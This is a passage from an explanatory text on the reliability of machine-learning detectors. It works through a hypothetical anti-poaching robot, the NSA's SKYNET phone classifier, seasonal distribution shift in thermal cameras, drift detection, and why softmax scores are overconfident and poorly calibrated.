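precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

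Unfamiliar conditions can make this much worse. If wet clothes and warm ground raised the false-positive rate to 30 per cent, the robot would flag 285 harmless people and only 14 per cent of its alarms would be for poachers. The table compares these cases with one in which poachers are much more common. Recall is 90 per cent in every case.

| Poachers among 1,000 people | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
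|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 50 | 30% | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| 400 | 10% | 360 | 60 | 86% |

With the same recall and false-positive rate, about a third of the robot's alarms are right in one reserve and six out of seven in another. A manufacturer therefore cannot promise a precision without knowing where the robot will work. With 50 poachers among 1,000 people, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 4.7 per cent for half the alarms to be right.

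Half of the periods in the Welgevonden experiment contained an intrusion, which is a very high base rate. If only 1 period in 100 contained one, the system would detect about 8 of the 10 intrusions in 1,000 periods and raise about 87 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 10 would be right. De Knegt and colleagues warn of this and say that each detection would need a further check, for example by a drone.

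A base rate of 5 per cent is only an example, but a similar figure appears in an article about TrailGuard, the hidden camera used in the Dudhwa and Tanzanian trials. Lifewire's *Smarter Cameras Could Save Endangered Wildlife* includes the quotation "Only 5% are actual poachers." That could be a share of the people who pass a camera, the images it sends or the alerts that rangers receive. Each would give a different base rate, and the quotation alone doesn't show that anyone measured one. The Tanzanian trial's 13 arrests and 40 photographed intruders suggest a higher share of suspects, but those figures cover only intruders, not everyone who walked past.

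The TrailGuard camera does not separate poachers from other people. According to Sierra Club's *The Trees Have Eyes*, movement in front of an infrared sensor wakes the camera, which takes about four pictures in a quarter of a second. A program on the device checks whether they show a human, a logging truck or another target it has been trained to recognise. If they do, the picture reaches the ranger station in about 30 seconds. Filtering saves power, because up to 75 per cent of pictures from ordinary wildlife cameras are blank, and sending them all drains the battery. One Earth's *RESOLVE TrailGuard ground sensors for advanced conservation monitoring* first describes the program as filtering out "non-human images" and then says that it sends only "images of poachers". These descriptions don't match, because a filter that removes only non-human images would also send pictures of a ranger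 patrol.

### What else the reserve knows

A defender of these systems can reply that reserves don't have to judge a person from one image. Managers know where their rangers are, who holds a permit and which areas are closed. In Zambia's Kafue National Park, for instance, managers use the EarthRanger application to follow patrol teams, vehicles and collared animals, according to Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025). If a robot reports a person exactly where a patrol is, the person is probably a ranger.

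Such information can help more than a better classifier. In the example with 50 poachers among 1,000 people, suppose that ranger positions and permits identify 700 of the 950 harmless people. The robot then has to judge only 250 harmless people, and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent produces 25 false alarms instead of 95. Precision doubles from 32 to 64 per cent with no change to the network. If unfamiliar conditions raised the false-positive rate to 30 per cent, precision would be about 38 per cent, still higher than the original 32 per cent in familiar conditions. These numbers assume that no poacher is a ranger or holds a permit, and that the robot is equally likely to mistake any harmless person for a poacher.

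The reply works best for the label "intruder". In a zone closed to everyone except staff, anyone else is an intruder by definition. A system could apply that label correctly with a good person detector, an accurate map and an up-to-date list of ranger positions. It could also be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a dead radio battery or a boundary that has moved.

The label "poacher" requires more evidence than "intruder". Once the system excludes rangers and permit holders, the remaining people include poachers, but also herders looking for lost cattle, travellers who have missed the path and villagers who have never needed a permit. A visible weapon makes poaching more likely, though a herder may carry a knife or a spear for protection. Not seeing a weapon is weak evidence against poaching, because snares are easy to hide.

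The reserve's records would show that no patrol is at the woman's position. If villagers may gather firewood there, a list of open areas would explain her presence. If they may not, "intruder" would be correct but "poacher" would still be wrong. The records can prevent some false alarms about her, but if the camera recorded no evidence of hunting, they cannot provide it.

### SKYNET and the journalist

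A US intelligence programme made a similar inference from phone records. The National Security Agency's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012, describes the agency's attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Analysts started with a handful of phones they believed belonged to couriers and looked for others used in similar ways. Their profile had 80 measures of calling and travel. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), which published the slides, adds that another presentation listed signs such as overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls.

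The analysts tested the method on seven known courier phones. They removed one phone at a time, trained a classifier on the other six and some randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the removed phone. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of 100,000 random phones. After the analysts added more training examples, that rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

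The programme scored about 55 million phones. If the rates held for all of them, 0.18 per cent would mean 99,000 false alarms and 0.008 per cent would mean 4,400. The slides do not give the number of couriers. If there were 100, the better classifier would find 50 of them, and about 1 alarm in 90 would point to a real courier.

The rates are also uncertain, because a miss rate based on seven phones can change greatly with one more success or failure. The analysts took the extra training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they selected some of their examples by the same kind of trait that the classifier was supposed to discover. After they added these examples, the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when known targets appear nearer the top of the list, fell slightly, from about 1/10 to 1/14.

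The analysts could concentrate on the phones with the highest scores, as the slides do, rather than treat every phone above a threshold as a courier's. Of the top 500, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". It suggests that the profile found people who interested the NSA, but not that those people were couriers. According to The Intercept, the top results included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone the slides describe only as "Sikh Extremist".

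One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone had the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, though not necessarily among all 55 million. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also lists him as working for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work required him to travel to meet militants and speak with them by phone, which could produce records similar to a courier's.

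The presentation contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it. Zaidan already had a number on a terrorism watch list, so the label probably came from an earlier intelligence file and not from SKYNET. The analysts presented his high score as an example of what the programme could do, but if the label was wrong, the score was a false alarm. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden and had known Zaidan for more than a decade, called him "a first class journalist" and said that by the standard applied to Zaidan, "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect".

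## How conditions depart from the training data, and what retraining repairs

The robot's detector learned from footage of animals, rangers and poachers on dry-season nights. Its training distribution is the range of inputs and labels that its developers drew those examples from, and how often each occurs. Any difference between that distribution and what the robot encounters in use is a distribution shift. New footage often reduces the errors that a shift causes, but whether it would help, and which footage developers need, depends on what has changed.

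### Four kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, P(y) is how often each label is the correct one, and P(y|x) is how likely a label is to be correct for a given image. How often an image and a label occur together can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not, so the images are new but the correct label for any given image stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, so each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same image now needs a different label. In semantic shift, an object in the image belongs to none of the detector's training classes.

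These terms are not standard, as *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) points out. "Concept drift" is used especially loosely. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) applies it both to changes in the inputs and to changes in how inputs relate to labels. *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of models that predict how buildings warm and cool, uses the term more narrowly. It treats the change from summer to winter as a drift in the inputs, and new insulation as concept drift, because the same weather then has a different effect indoors.

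A detector also makes mistakes when conditions match its training data, since some people and animals look alike even on a dry-season night. Developers can measure this ordinary error by testing the detector on footage recorded in those conditions but not used for training. Suppose the robot mislabels 10 of 100 rangers in such footage and 40 of 100 rangers on wet mornings. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the wet conditions account for about 30 of the 40 mistakes, but nobody can tell which 30. With only five rangers in each group, a similar difference could easily be due to chance.

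### Sorting the hard cases

| Case | What has changed | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| A ranger in a rain cape | The ranger's outline and warmth | Covariate |
| A person crawling | Posture | Covariate, if nobody crawls in the training footage |
| A season with more herders | How common herders are | Label, if "herder" is a class; otherwise semantic |
| A path newly opened to the public | Whether people on it are intruders | Concept |
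| The woman gathering firewood | Her true class is missing; so are wet dawns | Semantic and covariate |

The rain cape belongs in its row of the table only if wearing a cape doesn't indicate whether someone is a poacher. If only poachers wore capes in the training footage, the network may have learned to treat a cape as a sign of poaching. When rangers start to wear capes, P(y|x) changes too.

A crawling person is low and long, so the robot may well label the person "animal". If the training footage includes a few people crawling, this is an ordinary error on a rare but familiar input. No sharp line separates inputs that are rare in the training data from inputs that are missing from it.

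The herders show how label shift can be corrected without new images. Suppose that a detector has the classes "herder" and "poacher", and that its developers trained it on equal numbers of each. It gives one figure a score of 0.8 for poacher and 0.2 for herder. In the new season there are nine herders for every poacher, so each score has to be multiplied by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one:

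poacher: 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.16

herder: 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36

Dividing by the total gives 0.31 for poacher, and "herder" is now the better label. The correction works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities and someone knows the new frequencies. Without the correction, more of the robot's alarms will be wrong, as happens whenever poachers become rarer among the people it sees.

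When a reserve opens a path to the public, people walking on it look the same as they did the day before, but a detector trained to label people there "intruder" is now wrong about all of them. Adding new footage to the old would give the detector contradictory examples, so developers would have to relabel or discard the old ones. Correcting the map of where people are allowed would be simpler than retraining the network.

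The woman's case is harder because her true class overlaps an old one. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment* notes that a new class of this kind changes both P(x) and P(y|x). In the training footage, an upright figure with a thin dark line across it may always have been a poacher, and now it sometimes isn't. A developer could add the class "villager" and retrain, but if the two groups look the same in heat images, the new detector will confuse them too.

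### One harbour through the seasons

*Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of how a change of season affects thermal detectors. A fixed camera recorded the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, and the researchers kept two minutes of video from every half hour over eight months, 298 hours in all. They trained two detectors to find people using images from February, the coldest month, and tested them on images from January, April and August. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, the design the robot uses, and YOLOv5, from the same family as the small YOLO11n detector tested on drone images.

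The researchers scored both by mAP50, mean average precision at 50 per cent overlap, which counts a box as correct under the same half-overlap rule as in SPOT's tests. To find the average precision, one ranks the detector's boxes by score, notes the precision at each correct box going down the list, and averages these values, counting zero for each person the detector missed. If an image contains two people and the ranked boxes are right, wrong and right, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. mAP is the mean across classes, but "person" was the only class here.

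| Detector | Training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100 from February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5 | The same and 100 from March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN | The same and 100 from March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

Both detectors did best in January, which was as cold as February. By April, YOLOv5's score had fallen 39 per cent from its January level and Faster R-CNN's had fallen 60 per cent. Nikolov and colleagues call this concept drift, but most of it is probably covariate shift, because the images changed with the season while what counts as a person did not. P(y|x), the probability of a label given the image, may also have changed somewhat, because the camera recorded relative brightness and not temperature. A pale patch that could only be a person in February might be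 sun-warmed metal or stone in summer.

The loss did not increase steadily with temperature. April averaged 4.5 °C and August 16.9 °C, yet YOLOv5 scored almost the same in both. April was also the most humid month in the data, with an average humidity of 97 per cent.

To look for causes, the researchers compared the weather with each detector's F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall. F1 correlated with temperature at 0.26 for YOLOv5 and 0.35 for Faster R-CNN, and with humidity at 0.26 and 0.46 respectively. Neither wind speed nor precipitation correlated significantly with either detector's score. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relation accounts for, so temperature or humidity alone accounted for only 7 to 21 per cent of the variation in F1 between images.

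Adding a week of March footage raised every score, but it also doubled the number of training images from 100 to 200. YOLOv5 improved by 0.076 in January, when the weather was already familiar, which suggests that quantity explains part of the gain. It gained more in April (0.178) and August (0.128), when the conditions were new. Retraining on 200 images from February would have separated the two effects. April may have gained the most because its temperatures were close to March's average of 3.8 °C. For Faster R-CNN, the March images made almost no difference in August.

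With so few images, small differences mean little. In tests by Nikolov and colleagues, YOLOv5 trained on 100 images from the coldest day scored 0.801, 0.539 and 0.524 in the three test months, higher each time than when it was trained on 100 images from the whole of February. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that training images spread over a week or a month made all the models better and more stable than images from one day.

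### More data from the same harbour

The researchers' group later had far more of the video labelled. According to Aalborg University, the extended set has 1,069,247 frames from 188 days, with boxes around people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023) report in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* on a competition in which teams trained detectors on February footage and tested them on eight other months. The scores average the results at ten overlap thresholds between 50 and 95 per cent, so they are much lower than mAP50 scores and can't be compared with them.

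The organisers' standard YOLOv5, trained on all of February, scored 0.307 in January and fell to a low of 0.144 in July, a loss of 53 per cent. The winning team's detector fell from 0.414 to 0.257, a loss of 38 per cent. It then reached 0.478 in September, its best month, so a month's distance from February is a poor measure of how much its conditions differ from the training data. Months may also differ in how many people, vehicles and distant figures they contain.

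This time a longer training period helped. The winner's average over all months was 0.283 after training on one day, 0.331 after a week and 0.346 after a month. The longer periods also contained more images, but the extra weeks added little. The second-placed team used only a week's footage in the month-long track because more did not improve its results. Johansen and colleagues infer that variety in the training data matters much more than quantity.

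The detectors did worse in warm weather and better in humid weather. Johansen and colleagues suggest that humid days tend to be cloudy, which makes the scene more even, while broken cloud makes it patchy. If that also held at the reserve, the warm air and ground would be a greater problem for the robot than the damp on the morning it encountered the woman. But we cannot tell from the harbour data how a wet cloth changes the outline of a person standing near the camera.

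*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the dataset, with more than a million frames from nine months and almost 7 million labelled boxes. The performance of newer detectors trained on it still varies with the season. *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection* (Zaben and Islam, 2026) adapts YOLOv11m to thermal images. Zaben and Islam dropped the random colour changes usually applied to training images, which make no sense for thermal images, but kept random brightness changes to imitate changes in scene temperature and an ageing sensor. Their detector had an mAP50 of 0.610 in February and 0.438 in April. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later competition on the same data, with final entries from 14 teams, and again describes failures that depended on the month.

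The evidence suggests that better training data would help more than a better network. The two leading teams in the earlier competition used different designs, and both lost accuracy as conditions changed. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of drone detection in thermal images, reports that the make-up of the training data affected results more than the design or size of the detector. Even the best combinations of training data and detector missed more than 40 per cent of the drones, partly because of thermal crossover.

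### Drift alarms and relabelling

Nikolov and colleagues chose the March footage from Aalborg using a procedure that any operator of a fixed camera could copy. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on February frames. Its reconstructions are less accurate for unfamiliar scenes. They then trained two standard outlier detectors on the combinations of reconstruction error, temperature, humidity and daylight that were normal for February. They ran these on every day in the dataset and found that the first seven consecutive days with many outliers began on 5 March. They labelled people in images from the following week and retrained the person detectors.

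Such an alarm needs no labels because it measures change in the images and the weather, not how well the detector is performing. The autoencoder's error rose by about a third from April to August, while YOLOv5's score hardly changed. The researchers also compared retraining with no retraining, but not with retraining on a fixed schedule, so their results don't show that the alarm gave better timing than a schedule would have.

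*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) contrasts drift alarms based on the distribution of inputs with those based on a model's error rate. The error rate matters most, but someone has to find the errors to measure it. Rangers who respond to the robot's alerts learn which ones were false. Nobody checks the people for whom it raised no alert, so a rise in missed poachers could go unnoticed for a long time.

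Judging drift alarms requires knowing when the change began. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set period after that date as true, later alarms within the period as repeated, and all others as false. If the rains begin on 1 November and the period is 14 days, an alarm on 10 November is true, one on 12 November is repeated and one on 20 November is false. But seasons change gradually, and with a longer period the alarm on 20 November could count as repeated instead of false.

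An alarm that monitors the input images can detect a wet season or an influx of herders. It would miss the change in the path's legal status unless more people began to use the path, because the images would otherwise stay the same. An alarm that monitors the error rate could detect the problem if the people who check the robot's alerts know the new rule.

Relabelling is the only repair that can address all four kinds of shift, since people can supply labels for new conditions, record new frequencies, apply new rules and add new classes. It depends on the sensor and on people labelling honestly, and it happens only after the robot has worked in the new conditions for some time.

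### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is meant to avoid relabelling by combining labelled images from the old conditions with unlabelled images from the new ones. One common method trains a second network to predict from an image's feature vector which conditions the image came from. It also trains the main network to produce vectors that make this prediction difficult but still lead to the right labels for the old images. If this works, a ranger in the rain gets nearly the same feature vector as a ranger on a dry night, and the old weights still give the right label.

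This is a repair for covariate shift, but it can go wrong if the mix of classes has changed too. Suppose half the people in the old footage were poachers and only a twentieth in the new footage are. Making the two sets of vectors match would push the vectors of many harmless people towards the region where poachers' vectors used to be. The method also cannot detect that a rule has changed or that a class is missing, because detecting either requires labels.

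Developers of thermal detectors often start, as SPOT's did, with a network trained on ordinary photographs and then train it further on infrared images. The further training can make the network less reliable when conditions change. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2026) address this by blending the network's weights from before and after the infrared training. They report that the blend performs better on corrupted images and on a real dataset from outside the training conditions, and needs no extra training. The blending is done before deployment and requires no footage from the new conditions.

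### Synthetic thermal images

Developers can also make images of conditions or objects that they have never recorded. Barisic Kulas, Jurasovic and Bogdan (2025), in *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging*, built three-dimensional models of a drone and a deer and set by hand how warm each part should look, with hot motors and batteries on the drone. They rendered the models from the camera angle of a real thermal image and pasted them into it. A detector trained on the resulting images had an mAP50 of 0.995 for drones and 0.930 for deer. Adding the drones hardly changed its score for real people, which went from 0.925 to 0.923.

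The drones and deer in the test images were also synthetic, so the high scores don't show that the detector would find real ones. It may partly have learned what a rendered object looks like. A wrong assumption about viewing angle can lower the score sharply. It was 0.981 with random angles, but fell to 0.464 when the researchers rendered the training drones only from eye level and tested on views from above.

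A developer could render people in wet cloth for the robot's training data to address covariate shift, or add villagers with bundles of firewood as a new class to address semantic shift. Either would require a good guess at how warm wet cloth is at dawn. The developer would also have to think of firewood gatherers in advance, which the robot's developers did not do.

### Self-training in the field

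In self-training, a system collects images where it operates, a program labels them, and the detector learns from the labelled images. *Endangered Alert* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes using this method to protect cassowaries, large flightless birds that cars often hit, on a road in Queensland, Australia. The roadside cameras recorded more than 60,000 vehicles a week but only 17 cassowaries, so waiting for enough examples and labelling them by hand would have been slow.

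The researchers first cut cassowaries out of pictures from the internet and pasted them into views of the road. The detector trained on these images found 4.2 per cent of the birds within 100 metres. It then ran on a roadside computer, which sent 1.5 per cent of its recorded data to a server. A much larger model on the server, which can look for anything described in words, searched the images for cassowaries and for related terms such as "flightless bird". The researchers used its labels to retrain the roadside detector nine times over three months. The last version found 78.5 per cent of the birds within 100 metres, with a false-positive rate of 0.37 per cent, the same as at the start. Between 100 and 200 metres it found only 30 per cent.

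These figures are for colour images. Li and colleagues report that the thermal detector improved as well.

A version trained on data from March and April then controlled a warning sign for 62 days. The system raised 194 correct alerts, raised 59 false ones and missed 6 birds, for a precision of 77 per cent and a recall of 97 per cent. The true recall may be lower, because the researchers' list of sightings began with the birds that the detectors had reported. False alarms rose slightly in early June, when the weather changed. The researchers attributed the rise to data shift and retrained the detector on more recent images.

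The scheme suits covariate shift, and it can add a class if the larger model can recognise it. A model can identify a cassowary by its appearance, but no model can reliably identify a poacher that way, so the server would have no sound labels to provide. If the robot were retrained on its own labels instead, the woman's image would enter the training data as a poacher with a confidence score of 0.976, and the next version would be more likely to make the same mistake.

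### Adaptation during use

Some detectors adjust to each image without retraining. In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) divide a detector into specialised sub-networks and send each image to those that suit its appearance. They report the highest peak accuracy and the steadiest month-to-month ranking on LTDv2 and on a driving dataset with simulated drift. The weights stay fixed in use, so the detector can use only what its sub-networks have already learned. It should work best for conditions that recur, such as a rainy season, once the developers have footage from one to train on.

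Other methods change the weights as images arrive. Li and colleagues write that these often give up accuracy to save computing power. Without labels, the detector can also learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct. Because the weights keep changing, a person who approves the detector in May may be responsible for a different one by July.

### Predicting the loss without new labels

An operator who could estimate a detector's accuracy in new conditions from unlabelled images would know when to stop relying on it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models, which were classifiers rather than object detectors.

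One of the more successful methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new images uses its confidence. If the classifier labels 90 per cent of familiar test images correctly, the method finds the confidence level that 90 per cent of those images exceed, then measures what share of the new images exceed it. If 60 per cent do, it predicts an accuracy of 60 per cent. Another method compares the labels that different models give the same new images, because when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong.

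Yu and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They called a method effective if its correlation was above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two sets of photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise. Nine were also effective on a set in which the background changed, possibly because that change is mostly covariate shift.

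No method was effective on either set of wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, which are closest to the robot's situation. The best results were 0.669 and 0.440. The methods also failed on a set of portraits in which nearly all the blond people in the training images were women. Models trained on these portraits were confidently wrong about blond men, and one method ranked the models almost exactly backwards, at −0.92. A detector that had seen capes only on poachers could mislead these methods in the same way.

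An operator could use a perfect ranking to choose among several detectors, but not to work out how often the chosen one will be wrong. A reserve with one robot can estimate the robot's error rate by having people check a random sample of its encounters in the new conditions. If the robot is right in 70 of 100 encounters, its true accuracy in those conditions is probably between about 61 and 79 per cent.

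## Why a classifier can be confident about what it has never seen

A reserve can check a sample of encounters to learn how often its robot is wrong, but that takes time. The rangers who receive the alarm about the woman have only its score, 0.976. How far they should trust that score depends on what it measures and on whether anyone has checked such scores against what was really there in similar conditions.

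### What the softmax score compares

The woman's box got logits of 1 for animal, 2 for ranger and 6 for poacher. Subtracting 10 from each gives −9, −8 and −4 but leaves the softmax scores unchanged, because every term in the fraction shrinks by the same factor, which cancels. The score depends only on the gaps between the logits, so an image that fits "poacher" well and an image that fits every class badly, but "poacher" least badly, can both get 0.976. Some methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, such as the energy score, use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

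The score also depends on which classes are on the list. If the robot had a fourth class, "villager", and the woman's box got a logit of 7 for it, her poacher score would fall from 0.976 to 0.27, even though the image and the poacher logit were the same.

At best, then, 0.976 is the probability that the woman is a poacher, given that she is an animal, a ranger or a poacher. Suppose nine in ten figures that look like her are villagers, and the score is accurate for the rest. The probability that such a figure is a poacher is then 0.1 × 0.976, or about 10 per cent.

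*Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson et al., 2025) states that leading animal classifiers "almost always remain overconfident" about classes they were not trained on. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) calls confident errors "silent failures".

### Confidence far from the training data

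In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that one common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), gives high-confidence predictions on inputs very unlike its training data. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

For any input, some of these units are on and the others are off. As long as that pattern holds, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and its logits are linear within each region.

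Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing number α moves the input outwards in a straight line. A straight line can't re-enter one of these regions after leaving it, and there are finitely many of them, so the input eventually stays in one. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, one class's logit pulls further ahead of the others, and its softmax score approaches 1.

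Suppose the logits in this last region are 0.1α for animal, 0.2α for ranger and 0.6α for poacher. At α = 1 the poacher score is 0.44. At α = 10 the logits are 1, 2 and 6 and the score is 0.976, and at α = 20 it is 0.9996. The score rises with α even though the input becomes less like anything in the training data.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is nearly always true of a trained network, and it allows for a few exceptional directions in which classes tie. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

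Even so, Hein and colleagues found similar behaviour in images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and scaled up random noise until the network gave one class a score of 0.999. The median scaling factor was 8.1. After they limited the results to valid pixel values, 99.9 per cent still scored above 0.95.

Not every classifier is confident about unfamiliar inputs. A radial basis function network computes its logits from the distance between an input and the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, the logits become nearly equal, so with three classes each would get a score of about a third.

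### Confidence close to the training data

The woman's image is not far from the training data in this sense. Its pixel values are ordinary, and like many of the poacher images, it shows an upright pale patch with a thin dark line across it. A second experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that overconfidence on such inputs is a separate problem. They trained another network to give all ten classes equal scores on noise images, including noise adjusted to produce the highest possible confidence. The table shows the highest score for each image, averaged across images.

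| Test images | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The extra training removed the classifier's confidence on noise and most of its confidence on house numbers. It made no difference on photographs of other objects, which look most like the training images. An image of a firewood gatherer is closer to these photographs, because it resembles the training images of poachers.

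Ordinary training also encourages large gaps between logits. If a training image labelled "poacher" gets logits of 1, 2 and 6, the log loss is 0.025. Doubling them to 2, 4 and 12 leaves the label the same but cuts the loss to 0.0004, so training can keep widening the gap after the network has classified the image correctly. A new image that produces a similar feature vector gets a similarly wide gap, even if it doesn't show a poacher. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) suggests that networks also often take a shortcut to very confident scores by relying on fine visual detail, which is mainly what changes when conditions do.

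### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar footage

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 90 per cent of the boxes it scores at 0.9 should have the correct label. Developers can check this only by comparing scores with known answers, and the result holds only under conditions like those they tested.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct labels in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The table shows invented results for 200 boxes from dry nights and 200 from wet mornings.

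| Average score | Boxes in each condition | Correct on dry nights | Correct on wet mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 72 | 55 |

On dry nights the gaps between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy are 0.01 and 0.03, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02. On wet mornings the gaps are 0.25 and 0.20, and the ECE is 0.225. Based on the dry-night results, the developers could truthfully report that the robot was well calibrated, but a ranger who relied on that report on a wet morning would trust the robot far too much.

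A well-calibrated classifier's scores also don't necessarily show which of its answers are wrong. In the season counted earlier, 40 of the robot's 1,000 encounters were with poachers. A program that gave every encounter a poacher score of 0.04 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be no help in picking out the poachers.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct scores after training. It divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, which developers choose to make the scores fit a set of labelled examples. With a temperature of 2, the woman's logits become 0.5, 1 and 3, and her poacher score falls to 0.82, still above the robot's alarm threshold of 0.80. A real poacher with the same logits would get the same reduction. The method changes the scores but not the order of the classes, so the label stays the same.

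### Ambiguous evidence and missing experience

Uncertainty about the woman has two sources. The first is that a pole and a gun barrel of the same temperature look almost the same in a thermal image at 100 metres. This is aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. More footage from the same camera at the same distance would not remove it, but a closer view or a colour camera might.

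The robot's training footage also contained no wet clothing or villagers. Uncertainty that comes from such missing experience is called epistemic, and an operator can reduce it by collecting suitable new footage, whereas sending the robot closer helps with the first kind of uncertainty.

A single softmax score can't show whether a classifier is uncertain because the cases are ambiguous or because it has seen too few of them. A score of 0.5 for "poacher" may mean that the network has learned from many examples that such figures are poachers half the time, or that it has learned almost nothing about them. The network can also give a high score to a figure unlike any it saw in training.

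### Ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks

An ensemble can reveal some of the uncertainty that a single network's score does not show. Developers train several networks on the same footage, starting each from different random weights, and the system averages their scores for a new image. The networks should agree when the footage is enough to determine the answer, but otherwise they may have learned different rules and give different answers.

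Suppose three of five networks rely mainly on the outline of the legs and two on the outline of the head. The wet cloth hides the woman's head. The first three give a poacher score of 0.97 and the other two give 0.30, so the average is 0.70 and the robot raises no alarm.

Disagreement can be calculated using entropy, a measure of how evenly scores are spread. With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one class has a score of 1, to 1 bit, when both have 0.5. The entropy of the networks' averaged scores is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the part that comes from ambiguity, and the rest comes from disagreement. The table applies this to four networks that choose between "poacher" and "ranger".

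| Poacher scores | Average score | Total (bits) | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.976 from all four | 0.976 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average score but need different remedies. In the last row, both kinds of calculated uncertainty are low, whether the networks are right or wrong.

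A Bayesian network, in this sense, treats its weights as uncertain. In principle, it gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well that setting fits the training footage, then averages the settings' predictions using those probabilities. If only two settings were plausible, one with a probability of 0.7 that gave the woman a poacher score of 0.98 and one with a probability of 0.3 that gave her 0.40, the averaged score would be 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 0.81.

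Nobody can do this exactly for a network with millions of weights. Monte Carlo dropout approximates it by scoring the image many times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. Variational inference learns an average and a spread for each weight and draws new weights for each run. Versions that need less computation treat only the last layer as uncertain.

### Confidence under growing shift

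In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested these methods with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. To make the test images steadily less familiar, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Ideally, confidence would have fallen as fast as accuracy. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over all the distorted versions. A higher ECE is worse.

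| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
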